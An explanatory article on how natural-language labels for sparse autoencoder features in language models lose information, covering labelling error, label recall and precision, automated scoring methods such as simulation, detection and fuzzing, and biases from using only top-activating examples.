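# The Gap Between Sparse Feature Activations and Their Natural-Language Labels

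## What are sparse features and labels, and what does a label leave out?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to make the internal state of a language model easier to read. It rewrites a long list of numbers from inside the model as a short list of active units, called features, each with a strength. Each feature starts as an unnamed entry in a dictionary of thousands or millions, so researchers label it with a few words of plain English, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". Someone who wants to know what the model represents at some point in a text can then read the labels of the features active there.

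Both steps lose information. The features do not add up exactly to the original numbers, and a label is not enough to work out exactly when its feature is active or how strongly. The second loss adds to the first, and accurate reconstruction of the numbers is no evidence about how much the labels leave out.

### Activation vectors and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network computes a vector of numbers for each token, called its activation vector, and later layers use these vectors as input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analyzed a one-layer model in which this vector had 512 entries, one for each neuron in the layer.

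Reading such a vector one neuron at a time mostly fails. One neuron in that small model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a reader can learn very little from a high value on it. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. According to the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, the network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction in the space of activations, a pattern spread over many neurons, and these directions overlap slightly. A high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Only a few concepts are present at any one token, so the interference from the overlap is tolerable.

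If the hypothesis is right, the directions are what an interpreter should look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for them in two stages. The encoder computes one number for each feature: it takes a weighted sum of the entries of the activation vector x, adds a constant, and replaces the result by zero if it is negative. That number, zᵢ, is the activation of feature i, and the feature fires when zᵢ is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by multiplying each feature's direction dᵢ, a vector of length one, by zᵢ and adding everything up, together with a fixed offset b. Whatever the sum fails to reproduce is the reconstruction error e:

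x = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + e

Training adjusts the weights over a very large number of activation vectors (Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion) to reduce both the squared length of e and a penalty on the sum of the activations zᵢ. The penalty keeps most features at zero. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a heavier penalty leaves fewer features active but may lose information, while a lighter one gives a more faithful sum that is harder to read.

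*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a hypothetical example. In "Sally threw the ball to me", an autoencoder might split the activation vector at the token "me" into a personal-pronoun feature, an indirect-object feature and a playing-sports feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Up to about a third of the variance could therefore be in e before any features were labeled.

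### The label as a further step

The names in the Sally example come from a human author. The training objective doesn't refer to words or concepts, and when training ends, feature 31,164,353 is only a direction and a row of encoder weights. A person or, more often, another language model then has to read passages on which the feature fires and propose a description. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model specifically for this task.

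Bricken and colleagues' conditions for a useful decomposition included two separate requirements. The first was that we can describe when each feature is active in a way that makes sense on diverse data, and the second was that the features account for much of what the layer does. The field has paid more attention to the second. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe that researchers judge sparse autoencoders mainly on simplicity and on accuracy, meaning reconstruction error or the model's performance with the reconstruction patched in. These measures would not change even if every label in the dictionary were wrong.

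Templeton and colleagues describe feature 31,164,353 as responding to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are essentially all on references to the bridge, but it also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. A reader who has only the label would expect an activation of zero on those passages. Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the weak activations. Activation strength may reflect the model's confidence, the feature may represent related ideas at low strength, the dictionary may have separated its features badly, or the description may slightly misstate what the feature does. They do not settle which explanation is correct, but the reader's prediction of zero is wrong under all of them.

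The loss is easy to write down. Suppose a reader sees the text and the labels but not the activations, and writes down for each feature the value that its label leads them to expect. Call that value ẑᵢ. Putting it in place of zᵢ splits the activation vector into three parts:

x = (b + Σ ẑᵢdᵢ) + Σ (zᵢ − ẑᵢ)dᵢ + e

The bracket is the account a reader gets from the labels. The middle sum is the labelling error, and adding the reconstruction error gives the total error. The middle sum covers the whole dictionary, including features that are inactive at this token, because a label that leads the reader to expect an inactive feature to fire adds to the error, just as a missed firing does.

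A toy case with three dimensions shows how much the two layers can differ. Suppose the activation vector is (3, 4, 1), the offset is zero, and the dictionary has two features, one along the first axis and one along the second. The encoder gives them activations of 3 and 4, so the reconstruction is (3, 4, 0) and the error e is (0, 0, 1). The squared length of the original is 9 + 16 + 1 = 26, and the squared length of the error is 1. The reconstruction therefore keeps 25/26 of the squared length, or about 96%.

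Now suppose that the first feature's label is perfect and the second's is so poor that the reader predicts 0 for that feature. The labels then predict (3, 0, 0). The labelling error is (0, 4, 0), with a squared length of 16, the total error has a squared length of 17, and the labelled account keeps 9/26, about 35%. The autoencoder itself still keeps 96%. A reader who predicted 8 for the second feature would be as far off as one who predicted 0.

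The parts add up (1 + 16 = 17) only because all the directions are orthogonal, or at right angles to one another. Suppose instead that two features' directions have a cosine of 0.6, and the reader is wrong by one unit on each. The squared error is then 3.2 if both mistakes go the same way, or 0.8 if they go opposite ways and partly cancel, compared with 2 if the directions were orthogonal. Real dictionaries cannot avoid such overlaps. The largest one that Bricken and colleagues trained had 131,072 directions in a space of 512 dimensions. For a real model, the split into two errors still holds exactly as a sum of vectors, but the lost percentages cannot be added up feature by feature.

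### Putting the predictions back into a model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, carried out this substitution on a running model. They worked on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, and mainly used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a block of the network from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, of which 32 fired at a time. A second language model, Llama 3 8B, was given each feature's one-sentence label and a stretch of text, and rated from zero to ten how strongly the feature should be active on the last token. Paulo and Belrose rescaled these ratings to match the overall distribution of the real activations, fed them to the decoder in place of the real activations, and measured how well Pythia still predicted the next token.

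Swapping in the transcoder with its real activations reduced the model's performance to that of a version trained on only 25% of its data. Using predicted activations throughout reduced it further, to that of a version trained on 10–15%. This was about as bad as deleting the block's output, so predicting that every feature was always inactive, without using the labels, would have worked almost as well. A sparse autoencoder at the same layer gave similar results.

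The experiment covers one layer of a small model, with short labels and a modest predictor, and Paulo and Belrose expected that using a larger sample for the rescaling would improve the result. The experiment also shows that ẑᵢ depends on the predictor as well as the label, which the formula leaves out. A more capable predictor might estimate the activations better from the same label, so the labelling error depends on both. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who hoped that labels could replace the activations.

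### Label recall and label precision

A single figure for the total error does not show in which direction a label is wrong. If one ignores strength and asks only whether the feature fires, a label can go wrong in two ways. The feature may fire where the label does not apply, or the label may apply where the feature stays silent. Two ratios keep track of them:

- **Label recall**: of the passages on which the feature fires, the share that the label covers.
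- **Label precision**: of the passages that the label covers, the share on which the feature fires.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an everyday example that uses pictures instead of passages. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires only on the first three, the pets. The results for four candidate labels follow.

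| Label | Label recall | Label precision |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 | 1 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 1/2 |

The label "dog" is too narrow, which lowers its recall, while "animal" is too broad, which lowers its precision but leaves its recall perfect, like the correct label's. Checking labels only against pictures on which the unit fires therefore can't show that "animal" is wrong.

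In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) read a label as the claim that a unit fires on "all and only" the text the label describes. Precision tests the "all" and recall tests the "only". They tested 300 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an older language model, chosen from those whose machine-written labels had scored best, and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. These figures are for neurons and do not carry over to the features of a sparse autoencoder, but they show that a well-scored label can miss half of a unit's firings.

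Unlike the labelling error, recall and precision ignore how strongly a feature fires. In the toy case, a reader might correctly expect the second feature to fire but guess a strength of 1 when the true value is 4. Recall and precision count that prediction as correct, though it is off by 3 along that axis. Labels seldom give a reader any basis for estimating strength.

### Other names for the same quantities

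The literature uses other, sometimes conflicting, words for these ratios. Bricken and colleagues, and later Templeton and colleagues, evaluate the feature as a detector of the concept. Their *specificity* means that the concept is usually present when the feature is on, which is label recall. Their *sensitivity* means that the feature is usually on when the concept is present, which is close to label precision. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of all training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The 81% measures the feature's specificity, which is a recall of 0.81 for the label "Arabic script". The feature did not fire on several occurrences of the Arabic prefix "al-", where another Arabic-script feature fired, which lowers its sensitivity, or the label's precision.

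Sensitivity is only "close to" label precision because it can also be measured for a feature that has no label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collect passages on which a feature fires (mentions of watermelon, say), have a language model write new passages of the same kind, and count how often the feature fires on those. The pet unit labeled "animal" has a label precision of 1/2, but it would fire on every new picture of a dog or a cat, so its sensitivity is perfect and its low precision is due entirely to the label. The feature itself can also cause low precision. If a feature fires on some harmful requests and skips others much like them, "harmful requests" will have low precision however carefully someone words it. Tian and colleagues point out that the passages on which the feature fires don't reveal this problem, because they contain none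 of the cases that it skips.

Paulo and Belrose use "sensitivity" and "specificity" the other way round, with the label predicting whether the feature fires. Their sensitivity is label recall. Their specificity is the share of silent features correctly predicted to be silent, which is neither label recall nor label precision and can be high even when precision is very low. In their transcoder, a specificity of 99% would still mean about 320 features wrongly predicted to fire at each token, while only 32 actually fire. Even if the predictor identified all 32, only about one in eleven of its positive predictions would be right. Paulo and Belrose observed a lower specificity, around 80%.

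## How are labels written and scored?

Calculating label recall or label precision requires deciding which passages a label covers. A dictionary can have thousands or millions of features, too many for people to write the labels or make these decisions by hand, so researchers use language models for both. One model, the explainer, reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a label. Another, the scorer, reads the label and predicts where the feature fires in other passages. The researchers then compare these predictions with the real activations.

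### Labels for the neurons of GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure for single neurons at OpenAI, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and other groups later adapted it to sparse features. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and picked the five on which each neuron was most active. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives different settings, 50,000 texts and the top 20. GPT-4 read the chosen excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation, and wrote a short label. GPT-4 then used the label to predict the neuron's activation at every token of further excerpts. The label's score was the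 correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The vast majority of labels scored poorly, according to OpenAI's announcement *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which has the same title as the paper. It reports that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 at or above 0.8, or 0.6% of the total, and drew the 300 neurons for their own test from this group. Atkinson and Feucht note that the average score in layer 10 was 0.147. Lee and colleagues sampled neurons at random from every layer and obtained an average of about 0.12, with GPT-4 writing the labels and a smaller model, GPT-3.5, scoring them.

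Low scores could mean that GPT-4 wrote poor labels or that the neurons had no simple description. Bills and colleagues found some support for the second explanation by searching for directions in layer 10 that were easier to describe. They labeled a direction, adjusted it to raise the label's score, and repeated both steps. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average. Comparing them with ordinary neurons isn't fair, because the search optimized the score, but the result does suggest that combinations of neurons can be easier to describe than single neurons. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of such combinations without using labels or scores in training.

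### From activations to a label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source version of the procedure for sparse features, built at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The team applied it to autoencoders for two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The first step is to collect activations. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through the model in stretches of 256 tokens and recorded where each feature fired and how strongly. The choice of text determines which features can get a label. In the Gemma dictionaries with 131,000 features, 15% of the features in an average layer never fired on the sample, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. The explainer can't label the 15%, almost 20,000 features per layer, because it has no examples of them firing. When Paulo and colleagues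 switched to text closer to the model's training data, only 1% never fired, so most of the missing features respond to kinds of text that the first sample lacked.

The next step is to choose examples. Paulo and colleagues gave the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature. They drew these either from across the range of activation strengths or only from the strongest activations, and this choice affects how much of the feature's behavior the label covers. One of their example features fires in "will return to about its", "and a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

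The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, then receives the passages. Double angle brackets mark the tokens on which the feature fires, and a list of activation strengths follows each passage. This layout resembles one that Lee and colleagues tested on neurons. OpenAI's original list of tokens and numbers took 2,338 tokens per neuron, while plain text with brackets took 886. The simpler layouts produced better labels with GPT-3.5 as the explainer but made no clear difference with GPT-4.

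The explainer's instructions are to describe briefly what the examples have in common. It may skip uninformative examples, but it should not list several possible interpretations. These instructions are reasonable for a feature with one meaning, but for a polysemantic feature they are likely to produce a label that covers only one of its concepts or is vague enough to cover them all.

The explainer's label for the illustrated feature begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and adds that these often indicate "a return, reversal, or shift in position, state, or context". The label covers all four passages, which are about going back in some sense. It also covers "climbed into the car", which involves movement but no return, so the label is too broad if the feature does not activate on that phrase.

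Labeling a million features this way costs about $200 at the prices Paulo and colleagues assumed. To keep the cost low, they accepted that features depending on more than 32 tokens of context will probably get poor labels. They left such features for later work, reasoning that scoring would filter out the bad labels.

### Simulation

Simulation is the test that Bills and colleagues used. The scorer reads a label and a passage and predicts a strength for every token. If aₜ is the feature's real activation at token t, sₜ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over all the tokens tested, the score is the Pearson correlation:

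r = Σ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σ (aₜ − ā)² × Σ (sₜ − s̄)² ]

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations. Random guesses score 0 on average. Simulation is the only one of the five tests described here in which the scorer predicts activation strengths, but it compares only relative strengths. For example, if the real activations at four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 0, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 8 and 0, the correlation is 1 even though the third prediction is twice the real value.

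The score also depends heavily on which passages are used. Because features fire rarely, a small random sample of text would contain few firings or none, so researchers usually mix top-activating passages with random ones. According to Huang and colleagues, the score for GPT-2 neurons is based on ten excerpts, five of each kind.

This mixture favors labels that are too broad. A July 2024 EleutherAI post gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens contains "stop" 20 times, ten of them after "don't" or "won't", and the feature fires equally strongly on those ten. A scorer given the label "the word 'stop'" will predict that the feature fires on all 20. The ten false alarms lower the correlation over the whole text to 0.70. But if the test passages include only the occurrences on which the feature fires, the correlation is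 1 and the label looks perfect.

Huang and colleagues calculated how rarely the random excerpts would reveal such a mistake. They imagined a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". The five random excerpts can expose the error only if at least one of them contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of this is about 0.5%. The label would therefore nearly always get a perfect score, even though its precision is 0.50 when measured on equal numbers of both years.

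*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) proposes correlation as the better measure for neuron labels. It criticizes the common practice of checking a label only against the inputs that activate a neuron most, because this measures only recall. Correlation also penalizes false alarms, as the 0.70 in the "stop" example shows, but only when the test includes text in which they can occur.

### Detection

Paulo and colleagues prefer to treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier of passages. They argue that a sparse feature is zero almost everywhere, so correctly predicting when the feature fires, and using its average strength each time, could capture most of the variance.

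In detection, the scorer reads the label and five passages in random order, and answers 1 for each passage that fits the label and 0 for each that doesn't. With the label about movement and return, it answers 1 for "We needed to go back-to", a fragment about the term "regression", and one about game species that "were driven" somewhere. It answers 0 for a fragment about a baritone and one about students. Paulo and colleagues' main experiments used 100 passages on which the feature fires, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 on which it does not.

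To illustrate the score, suppose a smaller test has 10 passages on which the feature fires and 10 on which it doesn't, and the scorer answers yes to 8 of the first group and 3 of the second.

- Recall is 8/10, or 0.80.
- Precision is 8/11, or 0.73, because 8 of its 11 yes answers were right.
- Balanced accuracy is 0.75, the average of 8/10 right on the firing passages and 7/10 right on the silent ones.

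The first two estimate label recall and label precision, with the scorer deciding what the label covers. Unlike plain accuracy, balanced accuracy has a chance level of 0.50 regardless of how many passages of each kind there are. In its 2024 post, EleutherAI used 50 firing passages and 20 silent ones, so a scorer that always answered yes would have had a plain accuracy of 71%. The F1 score, another common summary, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is 0.76 in the small test, where answering yes to everything would earn 0.67.

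The precision of 0.73 holds only when the feature fires on half of the passages. If it fired on one passage in a hundred and the scorer's error rates stayed the same, about 97% of the scorer's yes answers would be wrong.

Detection tests whether a label picks out the right kind of passage, but not whether it identifies the right token or the right strength. Random silent passages are also a weak check on labels that are too broad. Few of them contain "stop", so the label "the word 'stop'" would also do well on detection. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that, because most features fire on less than 0.1% of the data, randomly chosen silent passages cannot show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a particular context. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* describes overly broad labels as a common fault and uses silent sentences similar to the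 firing ones to expose them.

### Fuzzing

In fuzzing, the scorer is given passages with some tokens in brackets and decides whether those tokens fit the label. In half or more of the passages, the brackets are around tokens on which the feature fires. The rest are decoys. In its 2024 post, EleutherAI made decoys by taking passages on which the feature fires and bracketing the wrong tokens. The *eleuther_fuzz* definition on Neuronpedia, a website that stores features and their labels, instead uses passages on which the feature doesn't fire and brackets random tokens, in the same proportion as in the firing passages. The first kind of decoy is harder to detect because the passage is on the right topic and only the position of the brackets is wrong.

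Fuzzing tests whether a label describes the right tokens, but the brackets give the scorer a hint. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, below the chance level of 0.50. When "is needed" is in brackets, the scorer can easily confirm that it is such a verb. Without brackets, the scorer has to identify which passages activate the feature, which is hard because verbs of this kind are everywhere in English.

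Fuzzing can also be easier than simulation. Another label, for web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and only 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer mostly has to tell bracketed web addresses from other bracketed text. Simulation requires it to predict which parts of an address the feature fires on, and the label doesn't include that information.

### Surprisal and embedding scores

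Paulo and colleagues also devised two tests that assign a number to each passage without having the scorer answer a question. Both check whether passages where the feature fires tend to get higher numbers than passages where it doesn't.

For the surprisal score, the number measures how much the label helps a language model predict the passage. If x is the passage, z is the label and z₀ is a stock description ("Various unrelated sentences"), the number is

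log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

A label about banks should make a passage about a bank's branches more predictable, and should do little for a passage about football.

For the embedding score, a small model of 400 million parameters converts the label and each passage into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. Each passage's number is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the label's. A search engine might rank documents this way, with the label as the query. This is the cheapest test, at about $50 for 100,000 features. Detection costs $588 and fuzzing $676 when Llama 3.1 70B is the scorer, and simulation costs at least $3,600.

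Both tests turn these numbers into a score called the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen firing passage gets a higher number than a randomly chosen silent one. Suppose two firing passages get 2.1 and 0.4, and two silent ones get 0.5 and −0.1. The firing passage has the higher number in three of the four possible firing-silent pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.50 for chance. Only the order of the numbers matters, so the tests don't need a cutoff for what counts as a yes.

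Scores on these tests depend mainly on topic. A label about verbs and prepositions of movement and progression scored 0.74 on embedding, because most of the firing passages mentioned motion, but 0.04 on simulation, because the scorer chose the wrong words. A label about logical operators and conjunctions, written for a feature that fires on words such as "plus", scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because sentences containing "plus" can be about anything and don't resemble a description of conjunctions.

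Across 800 labels, scores from similar tasks agree most closely. The rank correlation is 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation and 0.79 between surprisal and embedding, but only 0.15 between surprisal and simulation. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 labels fitted passages. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60, detection at 0.59, surprisal at 0.34 and embedding at 0.32. No single test covers everything, and Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one.

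### Typical scores

The table gives medians from Paulo and colleagues for Gemma 2 9B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. The simulation figures come from only 100 features. For the random labels, they paired features with unrelated labels, which gives a practical check on the theoretical chance level.

| Test | Measure | Chance level | Random labels | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Correlation | 0 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
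| Detection | Accuracy, equal numbers of firing and silent passages | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Fuzzing | Accuracy, equal numbers of correct and decoy markings | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Surprisal | AUROC | 0.50 | – | – |
| Embedding | AUROC | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

A detection score of 0.74 is about halfway between guessing and perfection. At that score, the scorer misclassifies 52 of 200 passages. Scores vary widely across labels, with the middle half falling between 0.63 and 0.85.

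The labels contain information about the features. Individual neurons in the same model scored 0.59 on detection, even when Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active neurons at each token. Features from an autoencoder with random weights scored 0.54. The best dictionary they tested, with 262,000 features for Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.83. The simulation median of 0.29 is higher than the 0.12 for random GPT-2 neurons, but those two figures come from different models, passages and scorers, so they can't be compared closely.

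Stronger explainer models write labels that score higher, up to a point. Labels by Llama 3.1 8B had a median detection score of 0.70, compared with 0.74 for the 70B version and 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human-written labels for 100 of the features also scored 0.74 on detection and had the highest simulation score, 0.36.

A 2026 forum study, *Automating interpretability with agents*, found a much larger difference between people and models. EleutherAI's software scored 84%, an AI agent built for the study scored 82%, and expert researchers scored 58%, although the researchers could test their own prompts and try steering with the feature. The study treats this as weak evidence that the quality of the features, rather than the labeling method, limits the scores. The researchers might have scored lower simply because, as EleutherAI pointed out in 2024, people don't always write labels with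 detection and fuzzing in mind, and a description that a person finds good may need a different measure.

A low score may therefore mean that the explainer wrote a poor label, that the scorer misapplied a good one, or that the feature has no short description. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object that such methods make it difficult to separate the quality of the labeling from the interpretability of the features. Paulo and colleagues designed a separate intervention score for features that fire in passages with nothing obvious in common but have a clear effect on the model's output.

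### Where the labels come from and where readers find them

Most researchers run this pipeline with existing software. EleutherAI distributes one such library, delphi, which *Automating interpretability with agents* describes as the current standard. The library's documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, includes a starting command that collects activations over 10 million tokens, has a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features of Pythia 160M, and tests the labels by detection. The command reports F1 scores and counts of each kind of right and wrong answer. Users can replace the random silent passages with ones close in meaning to the firing passages. The explainer then receives both kinds, which makes it less likely to describe something they share.

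Many readers find the finished labels on Neuronpedia, where Paulo and colleagues published theirs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) announced the release of the site's code and 4 terabytes of data. By 2026, the site offered more than 5 terabytes of activations, labels and related information. It also records how each label was made. For example, the page for *oai_token-act-pair*, Neuronpedia's adaptation of OpenAI's original method, shows labels by GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, each next to the name of the model that wrote it.

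Neuronpedia can list more than one label for a feature. For example, it labels a feature that fires on 0.080% of tokens as both "terms related to scoring and evaluation metrics" and "'score' or 'scores'". Only the first label would lead a reader to expect the feature to fire on "accuracy" in a table of test results.

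## When a feature fires, does its label hold?

A label that is too narrow misses some of its feature's firings. For EleutherAI's "stop" feature, a label that mentions only "don't" would leave out the firings after "won't". This mistake is likely with the usual labeling method, because the explainer is often given only the passages on which the feature fires most strongly.

The passages shown to the explainer are a small and unrepresentative sample of a feature's firings. A feature that fires on 0.05% of tokens fires 5,000 times in a sample of 10 million. The 40 strongest firings are only 0.8% of that total, and most of the others are much weaker. If those 40 are all about one bridge, the explainer will probably just name the bridge, even if the weaker firings are about other things.

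### An earlier warning from BERT

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a related problem with single neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. Bolukbasi and colleagues took one vector per sentence from the model's final layer, treated each of the 768 entries as a neuron, and read the sentences that gave a neuron its highest values.

In a set of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly all asked what a song meant. In Wikipedia passages run through the same unmodified model, the top sentences described dated events, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium and a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In sentences from novels, the top examples had people pulling a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Anyone who used only one of these collections would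 have confidently chosen a label that failed on the other two.

To find out how common this was, two annotators read sets of ten sentences from four collections. They did not know whether a set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the vector space, or sentences drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 neuron sets but in only 4 of the 29 sets drawn at random, so they were not just imagining patterns in whatever they read. But neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections, and random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 27 of 33 sets.

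Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of the vectors. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, and a simple linear classifier could tell the four apart with high accuracy. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar, whether or not the direction has a meaning in the model. In another collection, the farthest sentences lie in a different neighborhood and share something else. Bolukbasi and colleagues also allow for some annotator error and advise researchers to test a proposed meaning on several datasets.

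These results show that coherent top examples are weak evidence for a label, since even an arbitrary direction can have them. The results do not carry over directly to sparse features, which are inactive on nearly all text, whereas a BERT neuron has some value for every sentence.

A more varied corpus may help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies are less prone to the illusion because each promotes a particular next token, and because their top passages come from at least two parts of the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. For sparse features, Paulo and colleagues compared the Pile with RedPajama-v2, the corpus behind their main results. Median detection scores were 0.76 and 0.74, so features that fired were about equally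 easy to label with either corpus. This doesn't rule out the BERT problem, because a label can score well on the corpus it came from and still fail on another.

### Checking the weaker firings

Many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when people read only the top examples, so Bricken and colleagues checked features across the whole range of activation strengths. The label for their Arabic-script feature has an average recall of 0.81 over all firings, but it fits strong firings much better than weak ones. Only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script when the feature is barely active, compared with 98% above an activation of 5.

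Some apparent failures at low activations come from the test rather than the label. Bricken and colleagues also studied a feature for DNA sequences, using a simple program that recognized unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. At low activations, the feature often fired where the program found no DNA. In a grid of these cases, nearly all did involve DNA, but in formats the program could not handle, such as sequences with spaces between groups of letters. The recall of "DNA sequences" was therefore higher than the program measured.

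Few concepts are as easy to detect as a script or a four-letter alphabet, so for a wider check one of the researchers graded samples by hand. They divided each feature's range into 11 evenly spaced intervals from zero to its maximum. The grader scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, without knowing which samples came from features and which from neurons. The score combined his confidence in an explanation, how well it fitted the activations, how well it fitted the feature's effect on the output, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The explanations fitted the higher intervals better than the lower ones.

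Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature's learned direction may be at a slight angle to its ideal direction. Suppose the angle is 15 degrees. When the intended concept is present at strength 10, the feature registers 10 × cos 15°, or about 9.7. An unrelated concept at the same strength, whose direction is at right angles to the intended one, in the direction of the tilt, registers 10 × sin 15°, or about 2.6. If the encoder's constant is small enough that both concepts activate the feature, the strongest firings will all be about the intended concept. The unrelated one will appear only among the weak firings, so an explainer working from top examples never sees it.

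Templeton and colleagues carried out a similar check on Claude 3 Sonnet, with another model, Claude 3 Opus, as the grader. For each of four features, Opus compared about 1,000 activations with the feature's description and graded them from 0 to 3:

- **0**: the concept is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- **1**: it is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the token on which the feature fired.
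- **2**: it is loosely related to that token, or related to the text close by.
- **3**: it cleanly describes the text that activated the feature.

The strongest activations all got high grades, and the grades fell as the activations weakened. A feature that Templeton and colleagues describe as transit infrastructure fired strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges. Its weak activations included assembly instructions about which holes to use for particular parts. Templeton and colleagues see this as a generalization of the same idea, which is plausible, since a hole that something passes through is a bit like a tunnel. But a reader given only the label "transit infrastructure" would not have predicted it.

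Calculating label recall from these grades requires deciding which ones count as covered. Counting a 1 would make almost any loosely related passage a success. Templeton and colleagues chose the four features because their meanings were straightforward, so the results may be better than those for a typical feature. They also graded randomly chosen features and found them significantly more specific than neurons.

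Templeton and colleagues also mention interference inside the model as a possible cause of stray firings, in addition to the explanations they give for the Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak firings. The model's own directions overlap, so the model may be unable to activate a feature on exactly the right examples. If so, better labels or a better dictionary would not remove all the stray firings.

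### Choosing examples for the explainer

One remedy is to show the explainer some weaker firings as well. Paulo and colleagues tested this on more than 500 features of Gemma 2 9B. They gave the explainer either the strongest examples, a random sample of all the examples, or a fixed number from each of several groups ranked by strength. They then scored every label on their usual mix of silent and firing passages, with the firing ones drawn equally from each decile, or tenth of the firings ranked by strength. The median scores were close:

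| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random sample | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Fixed number from each strength group | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The 0.02 difference in detection accuracy is small, but it combines two effects that partly cancel. Labels written from the strongest examples were right more often on passages where the feature was silent and less often on passages where it fired. For example, a label that is right on 60 of 100 firing passages and 90 of 100 silent ones has the same accuracy, 0.75, as a label that is right on 75 of each, but its recall is 0.60 instead of 0.75.

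The loss of recall was concentrated in the weaker firings. Labels from all three methods did worse on the lower deciles, and those written from the strongest examples declined fastest. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test using only the strongest firings would have missed this decline. Researchers who both write and score labels using the strongest examples are testing them where they are most likely to hold.

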